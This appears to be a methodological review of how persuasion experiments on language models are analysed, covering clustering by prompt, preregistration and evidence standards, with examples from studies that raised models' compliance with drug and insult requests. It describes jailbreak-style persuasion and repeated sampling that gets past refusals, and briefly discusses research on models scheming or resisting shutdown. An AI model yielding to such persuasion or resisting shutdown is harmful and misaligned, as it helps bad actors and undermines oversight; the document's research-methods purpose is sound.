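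*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, compares a model's repeated replies with answers from different people. Replies to one prompt may be independent draws from the model's range of possible replies, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Treating them as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is and the confidence interval too narrow.

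According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Clark first described a similar problem in psychology in 1973, calling it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher might test many people on a short list of nouns and verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster in general. If the analysis allows for differences between people but not between words, the result may depend on a few unusually easy nouns. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with language materials and found that false positives could be at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases, so a test designed to produce them 5% of the time would do so at least half the time.

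The warning had limited effect. Judd, Westfall and Kenny wrote in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers still seldom took the choice of materials into account. They proposed using a mixed model, a regression that allows for random variation between both people and materials. In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks and research sites, and argued that ignoring such variation had led to many sweeping conclusions that the statistics don't support.

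Wells and Windschitl (1999) called the practical solution stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. Appeals to authority can differ, but the 2025 and 2026 Wharton studies each used only one for each request, so neither can show how much the effect of authority varies with the wording.

Meincke and colleagues made a modest claim in 2025, that certain prompts get different results from one particular model, so the number of conversations is the right sample size for it. Their 2026 claim is about language models as a class, so it needs an interval that allows for variation among prompts and models.

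The human experiments also have this problem to some extent. The 1975 door-in-the-face result came from 48 people, who count as 48 independent observations, but the experiment used only one large request and one small one. The pooled estimates have less of this problem because they cover many different requests.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the clustered ones. For n conversations with m on each prompt, it is

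n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of success, and 1 if each prompt always succeeds or always fails.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the average of m conversations with one prompt has a variance of

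σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

More conversations shrink the part divided by m but do not change σ²ρ, so a single prompt can never count as more than 1/ρ independent observations.

The loss can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same prompts could not have raised that figure above 465.

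Correlation can be even higher when a model repeatedly judges the same text. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models rate each item ten times. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the correlation ρ between repeated ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking a model judge to score a reply ten times is therefore a poor substitute for checking its labels against human ones.

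In the 2025 Wharton data, compliance with the seven control prompts for the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, which implies a ρ of about 0.65. At that ρ, all the conversations from one prompt are equivalent to at most 1.5 independent observations. The 7,000 control conversations together are equivalent to about 11 independent observations for estimating how often a typical prompt of this kind succeeds. But seven prompts are too few to measure ρ well. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate this correlation precisely enough to plan a larger trial.

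Jordan calculated what different designs would have done for the door-in-the-face result on Opus 5.

| Requests | Conversations per request and condition | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | ±19.4 |
| 60 | 1 | ±12.9 |
| 60 | 10 | ±8.6 |

Using 60 conversations per condition spread over 60 requests gave a more precise estimate than using 100 conversations spread over 10 requests. The effect on Opus 5 varied between requests with a standard deviation of 31.2 points, so even unlimited conversations on the same 60 requests would have reduced the margin of error to about ±7.9 points.

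Repeated refusals of one prompt are also limited evidence about how a model responds to other prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model does harm on 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of missing the harm below 5%. That calculation assumes roughly independent trials. If a model refuses the same persuasive prompt 299 times, that prompt probably doesn't work, but a reworded version still might.

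### The Wharton results with prompt pairs as the unit

A simple way to allow for clustering is to calculate one lift for each prompt pair and treat those lifts as the data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends similar paired comparisons when the same items appear in several conditions, because the items are then the sample.

For the 2025 drug request, the seven lifts are 90.5, 99.3, −0.3, 6.9, 29.1, 16.5 and 24.6 points. Their mean is 38.1 and their standard deviation is 40.1. The 95% confidence interval is

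38.1 ± 2.45 × 40.1/√7 = 38.1 ± 37.1

or 1.0 to 75.2 points, where 2.45 is the multiplier for seven values. Counting conversations instead gives a margin of about ±1.5 points, roughly 25 times narrower. The next table repeats the calculation for the insult and for the 2026 study. All of these intervals are recalculations from published rates, and the 2026 rows use the average lift for each principle across the three models and six substances.

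| Data | Mean lift | Standard deviation | Margin counting conversations | 95% interval counting prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, drug | 38.1 | 40.1 | ±1.5 | 1.0 to 75.2 |
| 2025, insult | 39.3 | 29.3 | ±1.5 | 12.2 to 66.4 |
| 2026, seven principles | 15.7 | 10.7 | ±0.5 | 5.8 to 25.6 |
| 2026, without commitment | 12.3 | 6.5 | ±0.6 | 5.5 to 19.2 |

Meincke and colleagues published the 2026 rates for each principle as whole percentages, so each lift could be off by up to a percentage point. This rounding explains why the mean is 15.7 rather than 16.0, and is too small to affect the intervals much.

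Another common approach is to keep every conversation in the analysis and adjust the standard error for clustering, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes for tests of language models. With this adjustment, a cluster of perfectly correlated conversations counts as one observation. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that such errors are too small when there are few clusters. The simpler calculation is therefore safer with only seven prompt pairs.

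A mixed model would need to let prompts differ in how often they succeed and let the effect of persuasion differ between prompt pairs. If the effect could not vary, the model would treat a 99-point lift and a zero lift as two measurements of the same quantity.

The clinical study by Omar and colleagues has the same problem. It reports harmful-choice rates with margins of about 0.1 points, but they ran each combination of case and condition ten times per model, and their mixed-effects model accounted for differences between the 20 language models but not between the cases. The margins therefore understate the uncertainty about hospital decisions in general.

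The 126,000 conversations are reduced here to seven numbers because they come from only seven prompt pairs, and a sample that small calls for caution. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* raises a similar concern about brain imaging. It points out that most researchers would distrust a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely use about that few stimuli.

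### Whether there is an average effect

The 2026 data support an average effect across prompts of this kind. The interval excludes zero with or without commitment, the most successful technique, but without it the average could plausibly be as low as 6 points.

The evidence from the 2025 drug request is weaker. Authority and commitment account for 71% of the total lift, and the other five principles average 15 points. The interval barely excludes zero, and it assumes the lifts follow a bell curve, which they clearly don't. A sign-flip test, which Jordan used to compare requests, avoids that assumption. If persuasion made no difference, each lift would be as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 128 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the seven lifts, only four give an average at least as far from zero as the real one, a probability of about 3%. For the insult request and for the 2026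 study, where all seven lifts are positive, the probability is 1.6%, the lowest possible with seven pairs.

These tests rule out chance in the choice of prompts fairly well, but they can't correct for refinement of the 2026 prompts, and they apply only to the models tested. The 2026 study used three models, which is too few for a useful interval of this kind because the multiplier for three values is 4.3.

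In Jordan's study, door-in-the-face had a significant effect on seven of the nine models, but there is no clear evidence of an average effect across models. The nine lifts average 4.6 points, with an interval from −11 to 20 when recalculated with models as the unit of analysis.

### How well the average predicts a new case

The prediction interval for a new principle, tested on the same three models and six substances in 2026, is

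15.7 ± 2.45·√(10.7² + 4.1²) = 15.7 ± 28.1

where 4.1 is the standard error of the mean. It runs from about −12 to 44 points. Without commitment, it runs from about −6 to 30.

The negative part of that range is doubtful. Four of the seven lifts lie between 7 and 10 points and one is 36. The formula uses a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve wide enough to include 36 also extends below zero. For the 2025 drug request, the same formula gives a range of −67 to 143 points, although a lift can't exceed 100. Switching to odds ratios, which have no upper limit, doesn't solve the problem. The average for 2026, calculated from the logarithms of the seven odds ratios, is 2.1, and the prediction interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.7, which again includes a backfire (a ratio below 1).

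The 21 positive lifts for combinations of model and principle are also a reason not to forecast a negative lift, even if they amount to only about seven separate tests.

A rougher forecast uses ranks instead of a curve. If a new principle is like a random draw from the same source as the seven, it is equally likely to take any of the eight places in the combined ranking. It then has a 1 in 8 chance of a lift above 36 points and a 1 in 8 chance of one below 7, so a negative lift should be less likely than 1 in 8. This is probably the more sensible forecast, although Cialdini's principles are not a random sample of persuasion techniques, and a first draft of a prompt might do worse than one the researchers had refined.

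Both forecasts are for an average over 18 combinations of model and substance. A single combination can be far from the average. For example, the lift for unity was 60 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 but 22 points on average.

Predictions for a new model or request can be even less certain. Jordan's results for door-in-the-face on nine models give a prediction interval of about −45 to 54 points for a tenth. On Opus 5, the average lift is well established at 36.5 points, but the prediction interval for a new request of the same kind is roughly −27 to 100 points.

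Testing more prompt pairs would improve the estimate of the average much faster than the forecast for a new prompt. If the standard deviation stayed at 10.7 points, about 50 pairs would narrow the confidence interval for the 2026 average from ±10 to ±3 points. The prediction interval would never become narrower than about ±21 points, because the effects vary that much from pair to pair. To forecast a new prompt more precisely, researchers would have to find out why some pairs produce a lift of 7 points and others 36.

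## What preregistration can and cannot fix

Psychologists responded to failed replications partly by committing to their plans in advance. In a preregistration, researchers post a dated public record of their hypotheses, materials and planned analysis before they collect data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Researchers who only preregister can still leave disappointing results unpublished, which is much less likely once a journal has accepted the plan.

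*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is implausibly high. Psychologists often plan studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. If every study met that standard and every hypothesis were true, about 80% of the results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in selective publishing and false positives "a plausible factor" in the gap between registered reports and other studies. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would also lower the rate of positive results.

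### Choices in an experiment on a model

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that can change the result of an experiment on a model. The table illustrates the main ones, mostly with results from Meincke and colleagues and from Jordan.

| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Control rates in the 2026 Wharton study ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording |
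| Request | Persuasion raised GPT-4o's compliance by 14.6 points for insults and 1.7 for drugs |
| Model | Door-in-the-face raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Temperature | Near zero, the compliance rate for a single prompt moves towards 0% or 100% |
| Judge and scoring rule | On Gemini 3 Flash, door-in-the-face had an effect of −2.2 points if both judges had to call a reply compliant, and +1.2 if one was enough |
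| Exclusions | Dropping 22 combinations raised the average lift on GPT-4o from at most 5.7 points to 10.4 |

With three models, ten wordings, three temperatures and four scoring rules to choose from, a researcher has 360 possible experiments. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented the agreement as a robustness check.

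Researchers who study people have many of the same choices, but each attempt takes time and money. Genschow and colleagues approached 410 people on the Cologne campus to test one version of door-in-the-face, so ten versions would have taken more than 4,000. Testing ten wordings on a model, with 100 conversations in each condition, takes 2,000 conversations that a script can run unattended. According to Vaccaro, one more version takes "seconds and pennies". The abandoned versions often don't appear in the published paper.

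Ordinary AI benchmarks are just as cheap to run, but their questions and scoring method are usually fixed in advance. A persuasion researcher writes the prompts and can rewrite them after seeing the model's replies.

### The best of ten wordings

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a technique has no effect on average. Individual wordings still raise or lower compliance, and their true lifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher writes ten wordings and tests each in so many conversations that sampling error is negligible. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best wording shows a lift of about

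0 + 1.54 × 15 = 23 points.

The researcher now preregisters that wording, runs 10,000 new conversations and gets 23 points again, with a narrow confidence interval. The figure is correct for that wording but overestimates the technique's average effect, which is zero.

A smaller pilot adds a second error, because with 100 conversations per condition and compliance near 35%, each measured lift has a standard error of about 7 points. The best wording would then show a lift of about 25 points in the pilot and 21 in a large repeat. The repeat removes the 4 points that came from lucky replies, but the other 21 come from the choice of wording, so more conversations would not remove them.

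Testing ten new wordings and reporting all of them would correct the estimate. Their average lift would be close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. Using new requests would also help, since a wording may have scored highest in the pilot only because it suited the request used there. This may have happened in the tests on GPT-4o mini.

Treating prompt pairs as the unit of analysis does not correct for researchers selecting the wordings that work best. If seven principles had no effect on average, but lifts varied between wordings with an assumed spread of 15 points, picking the best of ten wordings for each principle would produce an average lift of 23 points, with a typical confidence interval of 15 to 31. All seven lifts would almost always be positive. Even the best of four wordings would average 15 points, about the size of the 2026 Wharton effect. This doesn't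 show that selection produced that effect, since the assumed spread is invented and the team may have discarded few drafts or chosen among them on other grounds. But readers need to know how many drafts there were and how the team chose among them.

### What the persuasion studies fixed in advance

Jordan describes the 2026 Wharton study as preregistered. Neither the team's online summary nor the article in Knowledge at Wharton mentions or links to a registration, so these accounts don't show which decisions the team fixed before the main run.

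During piloting, Meincke and colleagues screened the substances without persuasion. They told Dolan that they also made their tactics subtler for newer models. Preregistering after this work could stop the team from changing the substances, prompts or scoring once the main run had begun, but it would not correct for any selection among earlier drafts.

Vaccaro's template for preregistering language model experiments asks researchers to provide their final prompts and to state how many versions they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. A researcher who tries fifteen prompts may have kept the fifteenth because it produced the expected result, though Vaccaro does not regard trying that many as misconduct.

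Choosing requests by their control rate is less of a problem than choosing prompts by their lift, if the researcher then remeasures the control rate. Suppose a model grants a request 90% of the time. It has a 34% chance of refusing at least once in four attempts, and when it does, its average compliance over those four attempts is 71%. A researcher who kept such requests and used 71% as the control rate would find a 19-point lift by repeating the request without any persuasion.

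Jordan screened requests this way on Opus 5 but ran new control conversations for the experiment, which removes this error. The Wharton team also ran its control prompts in the main experiment. Jordan selected the requests before running any door-in-the-face conversations, so the selection could not favour requests on which the technique worked.

The same reasoning applies to the 265 requests that Jordan rewrote to ask for explanations. Some of the originals had probably been refused by chance, so a few would succeed on every new attempt even if rewriting changed nothing. Jordan calculated that about 29 would succeed every time for this reason, but 263 did.

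Researchers can also fix in advance the range of effects they will call negligible. A researcher who sets that range after seeing the results can make almost any effect look unimportant. Chun and Elkins call their range of ±3 points pre-specified, but they give no dated public record to support this. The timing hardly matters for their main result, because the interval would also fit inside ±2 points.

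Preregistration matters more for their later tests. If they had registered a rule that the whole interval must fit, readers could easily have spotted the results where only the estimate fit. Jordan's safeguard depends less on records, because new control conversations correct the baseline no matter when the researcher decided to run them.

Preregistration does not stop a press article from choosing an unusually large result after the analysis is finished. Knowledge at Wharton illustrated the 2026 study with a 60-point rise from one of 126 combinations of model, substance and principle. With so many combinations, a few are likely to be far above the average. Preregistering the average as the main outcome helps readers put such an example in proportion.

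### What a registered plan leaves open

A preregistered plan can commit researchers to a poor comparison. If the persuasive prompt differs from its control both in who is asking and in how fictional the scene looks, registering the prompts doesn't separate the effects of those two differences. Preregistration also doesn't make up for testing each persuasion principle with only one pair of prompts. Registered reports can help with both problems because reviewers can ask for better controls or more wordings before the experiment starts.

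The model may also change between the registration and the run. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact version, the date of access and all settings, including limits on retries. Researchers who run a model themselves can fix much more in a registration. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes one that specified the command for running the model, the graphics card and its driver. It allowed one change of card and driver before the first replication call, and any later change would stop the experiment. Researchers who use a company's hosted model cannot control these details, even if they name a snapshot.

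A more basic difficulty is that a researcher can run the whole experiment on a released model, find a configuration that works, preregister it and run it again. Preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist yet, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They propose registering the procedure and the rules for which future models qualify, then running the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

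The test used two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the later day about half the time. The test covered 20 models and 11 configurations. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not carry over to the next model released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

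The diet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if it favoured the later day in at least 53% of 100 comparisons. Chance alone would produce that result 31% of the time, so 69% of accidental successes would fail on the next model anyway. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, to detect small shifts, and also report results for other thresholds. The review task has less of this problem because the true share is zero. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered in March 2026 before testing the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had produced false effects on the previous model failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

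The protocol works better for studies that use a model as a measuring instrument than for studies of the model itself. The share of AI-written reviews from 2020 is the same whichever model does the counting, so a changed answer indicates a measurement problem. Persuadability, however, can differ between models. If a flattering prompt failed on the next release, the original effect might have come from selection, or the new model might be less susceptible to flattery. The protocol is therefore a good test of a claim about language models as a class, such as the one Meincke and colleagues made in 2026. To test a claim about one snapshot, researchers need to try new prompts and requests on that snapshot.

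Some model researchers already preregister their work. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of code generation, is preregistered, according to its subtitle. But preregistration would hinder red-teaming, in which testers search for any prompt that makes a model misbehave, because they need to follow up whatever looks promising. If they try ten wordings, they are right to report the most effective one, because an attacker would use it. A wording that raises compliance by 23 points is a real weakness in that model even if the technique behind it has no average effect.

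Vaccaro proposes separating exploration from confirmation. Researchers can search freely, label what they find as exploratory, and register only the later test of a specific hypothesis. Because conversations with a model cost little to run, researchers can test a claim on new ones as easily as they can search for a good prompt. Chun and Elkins made this distinction with their ambiguous academic case, recommending a preregistered follow-up instead of treating the result as an established effect.

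## What each kind of susceptibility claim needs as evidence

People who say that language models are susceptible to persuasion can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the usual one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the treatment would help other patients requires an inference, and calling it superior also requires a judgment about how much side effects and cost should count. Persuasion researchers take similar steps when they use one prompt's compliance rate to draw a conclusion about how safe models are.

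### Six claims, from one prompt to real use

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt raises compliance on this snapshot | New conversations with the prompt and its control, scored by a judge whose error rates people have measured | No lift in a large repeat on the same snapshot |
| This technique does so across wordings | A positive average over many independently written prompt pairs and sampled requests, with an interval that treats these as the sample | An average near zero with new wordings, or one no larger than the gap between two neutral wordings |
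| The technique works across models | Positive averages on models from several companies, chosen without regard to the result | A clear fall in compliance on some of them |
| It works because of social influence | A lift that remains when the control has the same information, length and earlier turns but no social cue | An equal lift from text with no social content |
| Models respond as people do | The same experiment on people and models, including conditions that weaken or reverse the effect in people | A different pattern across those conditions |
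| The effect raises risk in real use | Realistic conversations in which persuasion gets users correct, harmful help that they could not get as easily by just asking | Equal success from plain or repeated requests, or replies that are no use to anyone |

The claims become broader down the table, but a claim need not depend on all those above it. A prompt can be dangerous even if social influence doesn't explain its effect and it wouldn't work on a person.

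One model that shows the opposite effect refutes a claim about all models but not a claim about most of them, so researchers should state which they mean. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a clear rise in compliance on only four of nine models, which counts against both claims for the form of the technique it tested.

Claims about causes are the hardest to support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated pleas for an orange. A simpler explanation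 than grammar was that Nim had learned that signing a lot brings treats.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies fail to rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the model has conflicting instructions. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. They suggest repeating the test with a harmless story, in which the model has instructions to recommend one dessert but information that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the conflict may explain the behaviour without any wish to survive.

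An experimenter could make the same substitution in a persuasion study by replacing a famous scientist's request with a plain statement that the request is for teaching, then checking whether compliance rises as much.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, explains that a valid test should agree with tests of similar things and only with those. If deference to authority is a real tendency in models, the models that respond most to an expert's endorsement should also respond most to an official's order, and they should not simply be the models that respond most to any added text.

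To show that models respond as people do, researchers need to find an effect that goes in the same direction and depends on the same conditions. Door-in-the-face works on people mainly when the request serves a good cause. Jordan had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer versions of the same requests that differed only in who would benefit. It refused 74.8% of those that helped others and 76.5% of those that helped the user, a difference well within chance. This is some evidence against a human-like pattern, but it concerns refusals in general, and Jordan's test of door-in-the-face on such versions was too small to be conclusive.

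Wording can also make models seem more like people than the data show. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models which detect a tactic "rebel against it", based on the observation that compliance fell with cruder prompts. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such language is hard to avoid, but recommend using it only where an experiment has established the mental state it implies. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

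A claim about risk in real use needs more evidence than a high compliance rate. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts a checklist that economists use when they survey people about what they would pay for something. The checklist includes whether a model's statements match its actions and whether it behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real. Persuasion experiments rarely test either. The scale that Meincke and colleagues used in 2026 measures how complete an answer is but not whether it is correct, and wrong instructions may be less useful to a criminal than a refusal that leads them to look for the answer elsewhere.

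### A standard for persuasion experiments

A study that makes a claim about a technique should include the following:

- Wordings: at least ten per technique and preferably several dozen, from more than one writer, all finished before anyone sees how well they work.
- Requests: a sample drawn by a stated rule, including some that models almost always refuse.
- Matched controls: one for each wording, with the same content apart from the persuasion cue.
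- Added-text control: nonsense or neutral text of similar length.
- Direct request: the same request with nothing around it.
- Positive control: a change that ought to alter the response.
- Judges: scoring without knowledge of the condition, and human labels for a sample of replies from every condition and model.
- Intervals: clustered by prompt and by request.
- Snapshots: a dated version and the settings for each model.
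- Smallest effect of interest: a threshold set before data collection, below which the researchers will call an effect negligible.
- Independent repeat: another team runs the original prompts and then adds its own.

A claim that a model is unsafe because it grants certain requests also needs evidence that granting them would be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the company's policy for one prompt, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A high compliance rate on such prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

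Human checks need to cover each model because a judge's error rates can differ between models as well as between conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Hiding the condition from the judge helps, but it is never complete because the reply itself can reveal the condition, for example by thanking the user for a compliment.

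An independent repeat is useful even when one team can run the same prompt 1,000 times, because a second team would bring its own judge and write its own wordings, which the original team can't do for itself. *Validity Without Ground Truth* notes that repeated sampling makes a model's reliability easy to measure, but that stability across model versions is a separate question.

The list is short compared with the 730 items that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew from 52 studies recommending practices for evaluating AI. The paper also found agreement that reporting is a weak area. Not every experiment has to meet every requirement. A claim about one prompt on one model snapshot needs only a control, a checked judge and enough new conversations.

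### Dividing 12,000 conversations

More prompts do not have to mean more conversations. Suppose that researchers can afford 12,000 conversations to test one technique on one snapshot, half of them persuasive and half control. Each prompt pair makes a different request. The 95% margin of error for the average lift is then

t·√((τ² + s²/m)/k)

where k is the number of prompt pairs, m is the number of conversations per prompt, τ is the standard deviation of the true lifts from pair to pair, and t is the multiplier that goes with k pairs. The remaining term, s², is the chance variation when one persuasive conversation is compared with one control conversation:

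s² = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

With made-up compliance rates of 50% and 35%, s is 69 points. If τ is 15 points, the designs compare as follows.

| Prompt pairs | Conversations per prompt | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | ±15.9 |
| 60 | 100 | ±4.3 |
| 300 | 20 | ±2.4 |
| 6,000 | 1 | ±1.8 |

With six pairs, the interval around even a 15-point average lift would include zero. Counting conversations as the sample would give an interval of about ±1.7 points for all four designs.

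Increasing the number of pairs from 6 to 60 removes almost three-quarters of the margin. Increasing it further to 6,000 removes more than half of what is left, but requires writing a hundred times as many prompts. With one conversation per prompt, the researchers also couldn't tell real differences between prompts from luck. Between 60 and 300 pairs therefore seems sensible here.

Repeating a prompt many times can be even less useful than the formula suggests, because repeats add little when the model nearly always answers the same way. Jordan found that the final replies were word-for-word identical in 23.3% of comparisons between repeated conversations with GPT-5.6 sol.

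The researchers could add the standard's extra controls, a direct request and a neutral-text condition, without running more conversations. If they kept 60 pairs and ran 50 conversations per pair in each of the four conditions, the total would still be 12,000, and the margin would grow only from ±4.3 to ±4.6 points. With the same total, they could also run all four conditions on five models, using ten conversations per pair in each condition, and the margin for each model would be about ±6.8 points.

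Using fewer requests increases the standard error much more. Suppose the 15-point spread combines a spread of 9 points between wordings and 12 between requests (9² + 12² = 15²). If the 60 pairs covered only two requests, the standard error of the average would be 8.6 points instead of 2.1. Adding wordings can't make up for this because the differences between requests would still be averaged over only two requests.

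The number of pairs also affects whether an experiment can show that an effect is negligible. If the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, six pairs are too few, because the interval is wider than the whole range from −5 to 5. With 60 pairs, the experiment could show this only if the estimate fell within 0.7 points of zero, and with 300, only if it fell within about 2.5 points.

### Three studies against the standard

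The table compares three studies with the standard and then with the six claims.

| Requirement or claim | Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | Jordan | Chun and Elkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings | One prompt pair per principle | One template | Six hardship stories per case |
| Requests | Six, drawn by rule from those that models sometimes grant | 60 of one type, plus benchmark refusals | Nine cases written for the study |
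| Matched control | Yes, except for commitment | Unrelated refusal | Neutral passage |
| Added-text control | None in the team's summary | Harmless opening question | The same neutral passage |
| Direct request | Only as the control for commitment | Yes | Not in the main experiment |
| Positive control | None in the team's summary | Rewritten benchmark requests, in effect | Yes |
| Judge | One model judge; people checked 70 conversations | Two judges blind to condition; one person checked 100 replies | Little need for one, since models gave decisions in a fixed format |
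| Clustered intervals | None in the team's summary | By request | Partly |
| Named snapshots | GPT-5 mini at least | One of nine models | Partly, including open-weight models |
| Smallest effect of interest | None in the team's summary | None stated | 3 points |
| Repeat by another team | None known | None known | None known |
| This prompt, this snapshot | Supports a lift | Supports lifts and falls on the versions served in August 2026 | Main test finds no average shift |
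| This technique, across wordings | Supports an average for the seven pairs, not for any one principle | Supports it on some models for one template | Supports a negligible effect of stories when the rules exclude them |
| Across models | Supports it for three smaller models | Counts against it | Supports a negligible average over eight models |
| Because of social influence | Does not separate it from information about the user | Partial: the retreat helps, but so may staying on topic | Not tested |
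| As people do | Same direction as in people; no human comparison | Mixed, mostly against | No human comparison |
| Risk in real use | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Meincke and colleagues have good evidence that their prompts raised compliance on the models they tested. Their claim that language models as a class are susceptible needs tests with more wordings and more models. The 60-point rise that Knowledge at Wharton featured supports only the claim in the top row of the first table.

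Jordan has the most careful scoring of the three, but states that results from 60 requests of one type "license no claim about persuasion at large". The study is more informative as a refutation, because one well-measured fall in compliance is enough to disprove the claim that a technique helps on every model, which no number of similar requests could prove.

Chun and Elkins varied their stories most systematically, using three levels of emotional intensity, each in an eloquent and a terse style. Approvals shifted by −0.1 points with the mildest stories, 0.6 with the middle level and −0.6 with the strongest. If the average concealed a real effect, one would expect stronger stories to produce more of it, but they didn't.

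The same study also shows why researchers should report how often a model gives no valid answer. Mistral-7B gave none in 24.6% of trials with neutral text and 17.8% of trials with a story. Its measured shift was −2.6 points, but the uneven loss of answers could have moved that figure by up to 5.8 points in either direction, so Chun and Elkins treat the result for that model as only suggestive.

### When one success is enough

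Security researchers could fairly object that most of this standard is irrelevant because attackers don't use the average prompt. If 59 of 60 wordings always fail and one always works, the average compliance rate is under 2%, and a report that gave only the average would hide a serious weakness. Attackers can also keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. By this argument, a handful of conversations can be enough to justify a warning, and waiting for sixty wordings and a second team only delays it.

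The objection is correct when the claim is only that a weakness exists. If a prompt succeeds in ten out of ten new conversations, its true success rate on that model snapshot is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Someone must still read the replies to confirm that they contain what the user asked for, but the claim doesn't require a sample of wordings. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such an "existence proof" from their criticism. Researchers can also partly address the objection by publishing the result for every prompt along with the average, and by rerunning the most successful prompt in new conversations.

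Summerfield and colleagues add that even a worst case has to be repeatable. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and a spectator can tell which only by watching more points.

A confirmed success is much weaker evidence that a technique caused it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful prompt for the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one reply per prompt for the second. The figures therefore don't show which method works better.

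Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model up to 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes replies unusually varied. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study reported success rates on that model of 88% for the best of 17 attack methods and below 60% for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone seems to have done about as well as the best attack method. Repeated attempts may also explain why a persuasive prompt works on the fortieth try.

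To fix a weakness, a company needs to know its cause. Suppose a model complies when a prompt sets a fictional scene in which a famous scientist asks for help. If the fictional scene caused the compliance but the company blames the scientist's fame, it might train the model to distrust famous names and leave the weakness in place. The company also needs to know how common each weakness is, because if it can't fix everything at once, it should start with the ones ordinary users are most likely to find.

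High stakes are a good reason to act sooner on weak evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger. A company can block a dangerous prompt the day someone reports it without accepting any general claim about authority or flattery. In the case of scheming, Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, because judging evidence by how much the outcome matters encourages groupthink and confirmation bias.

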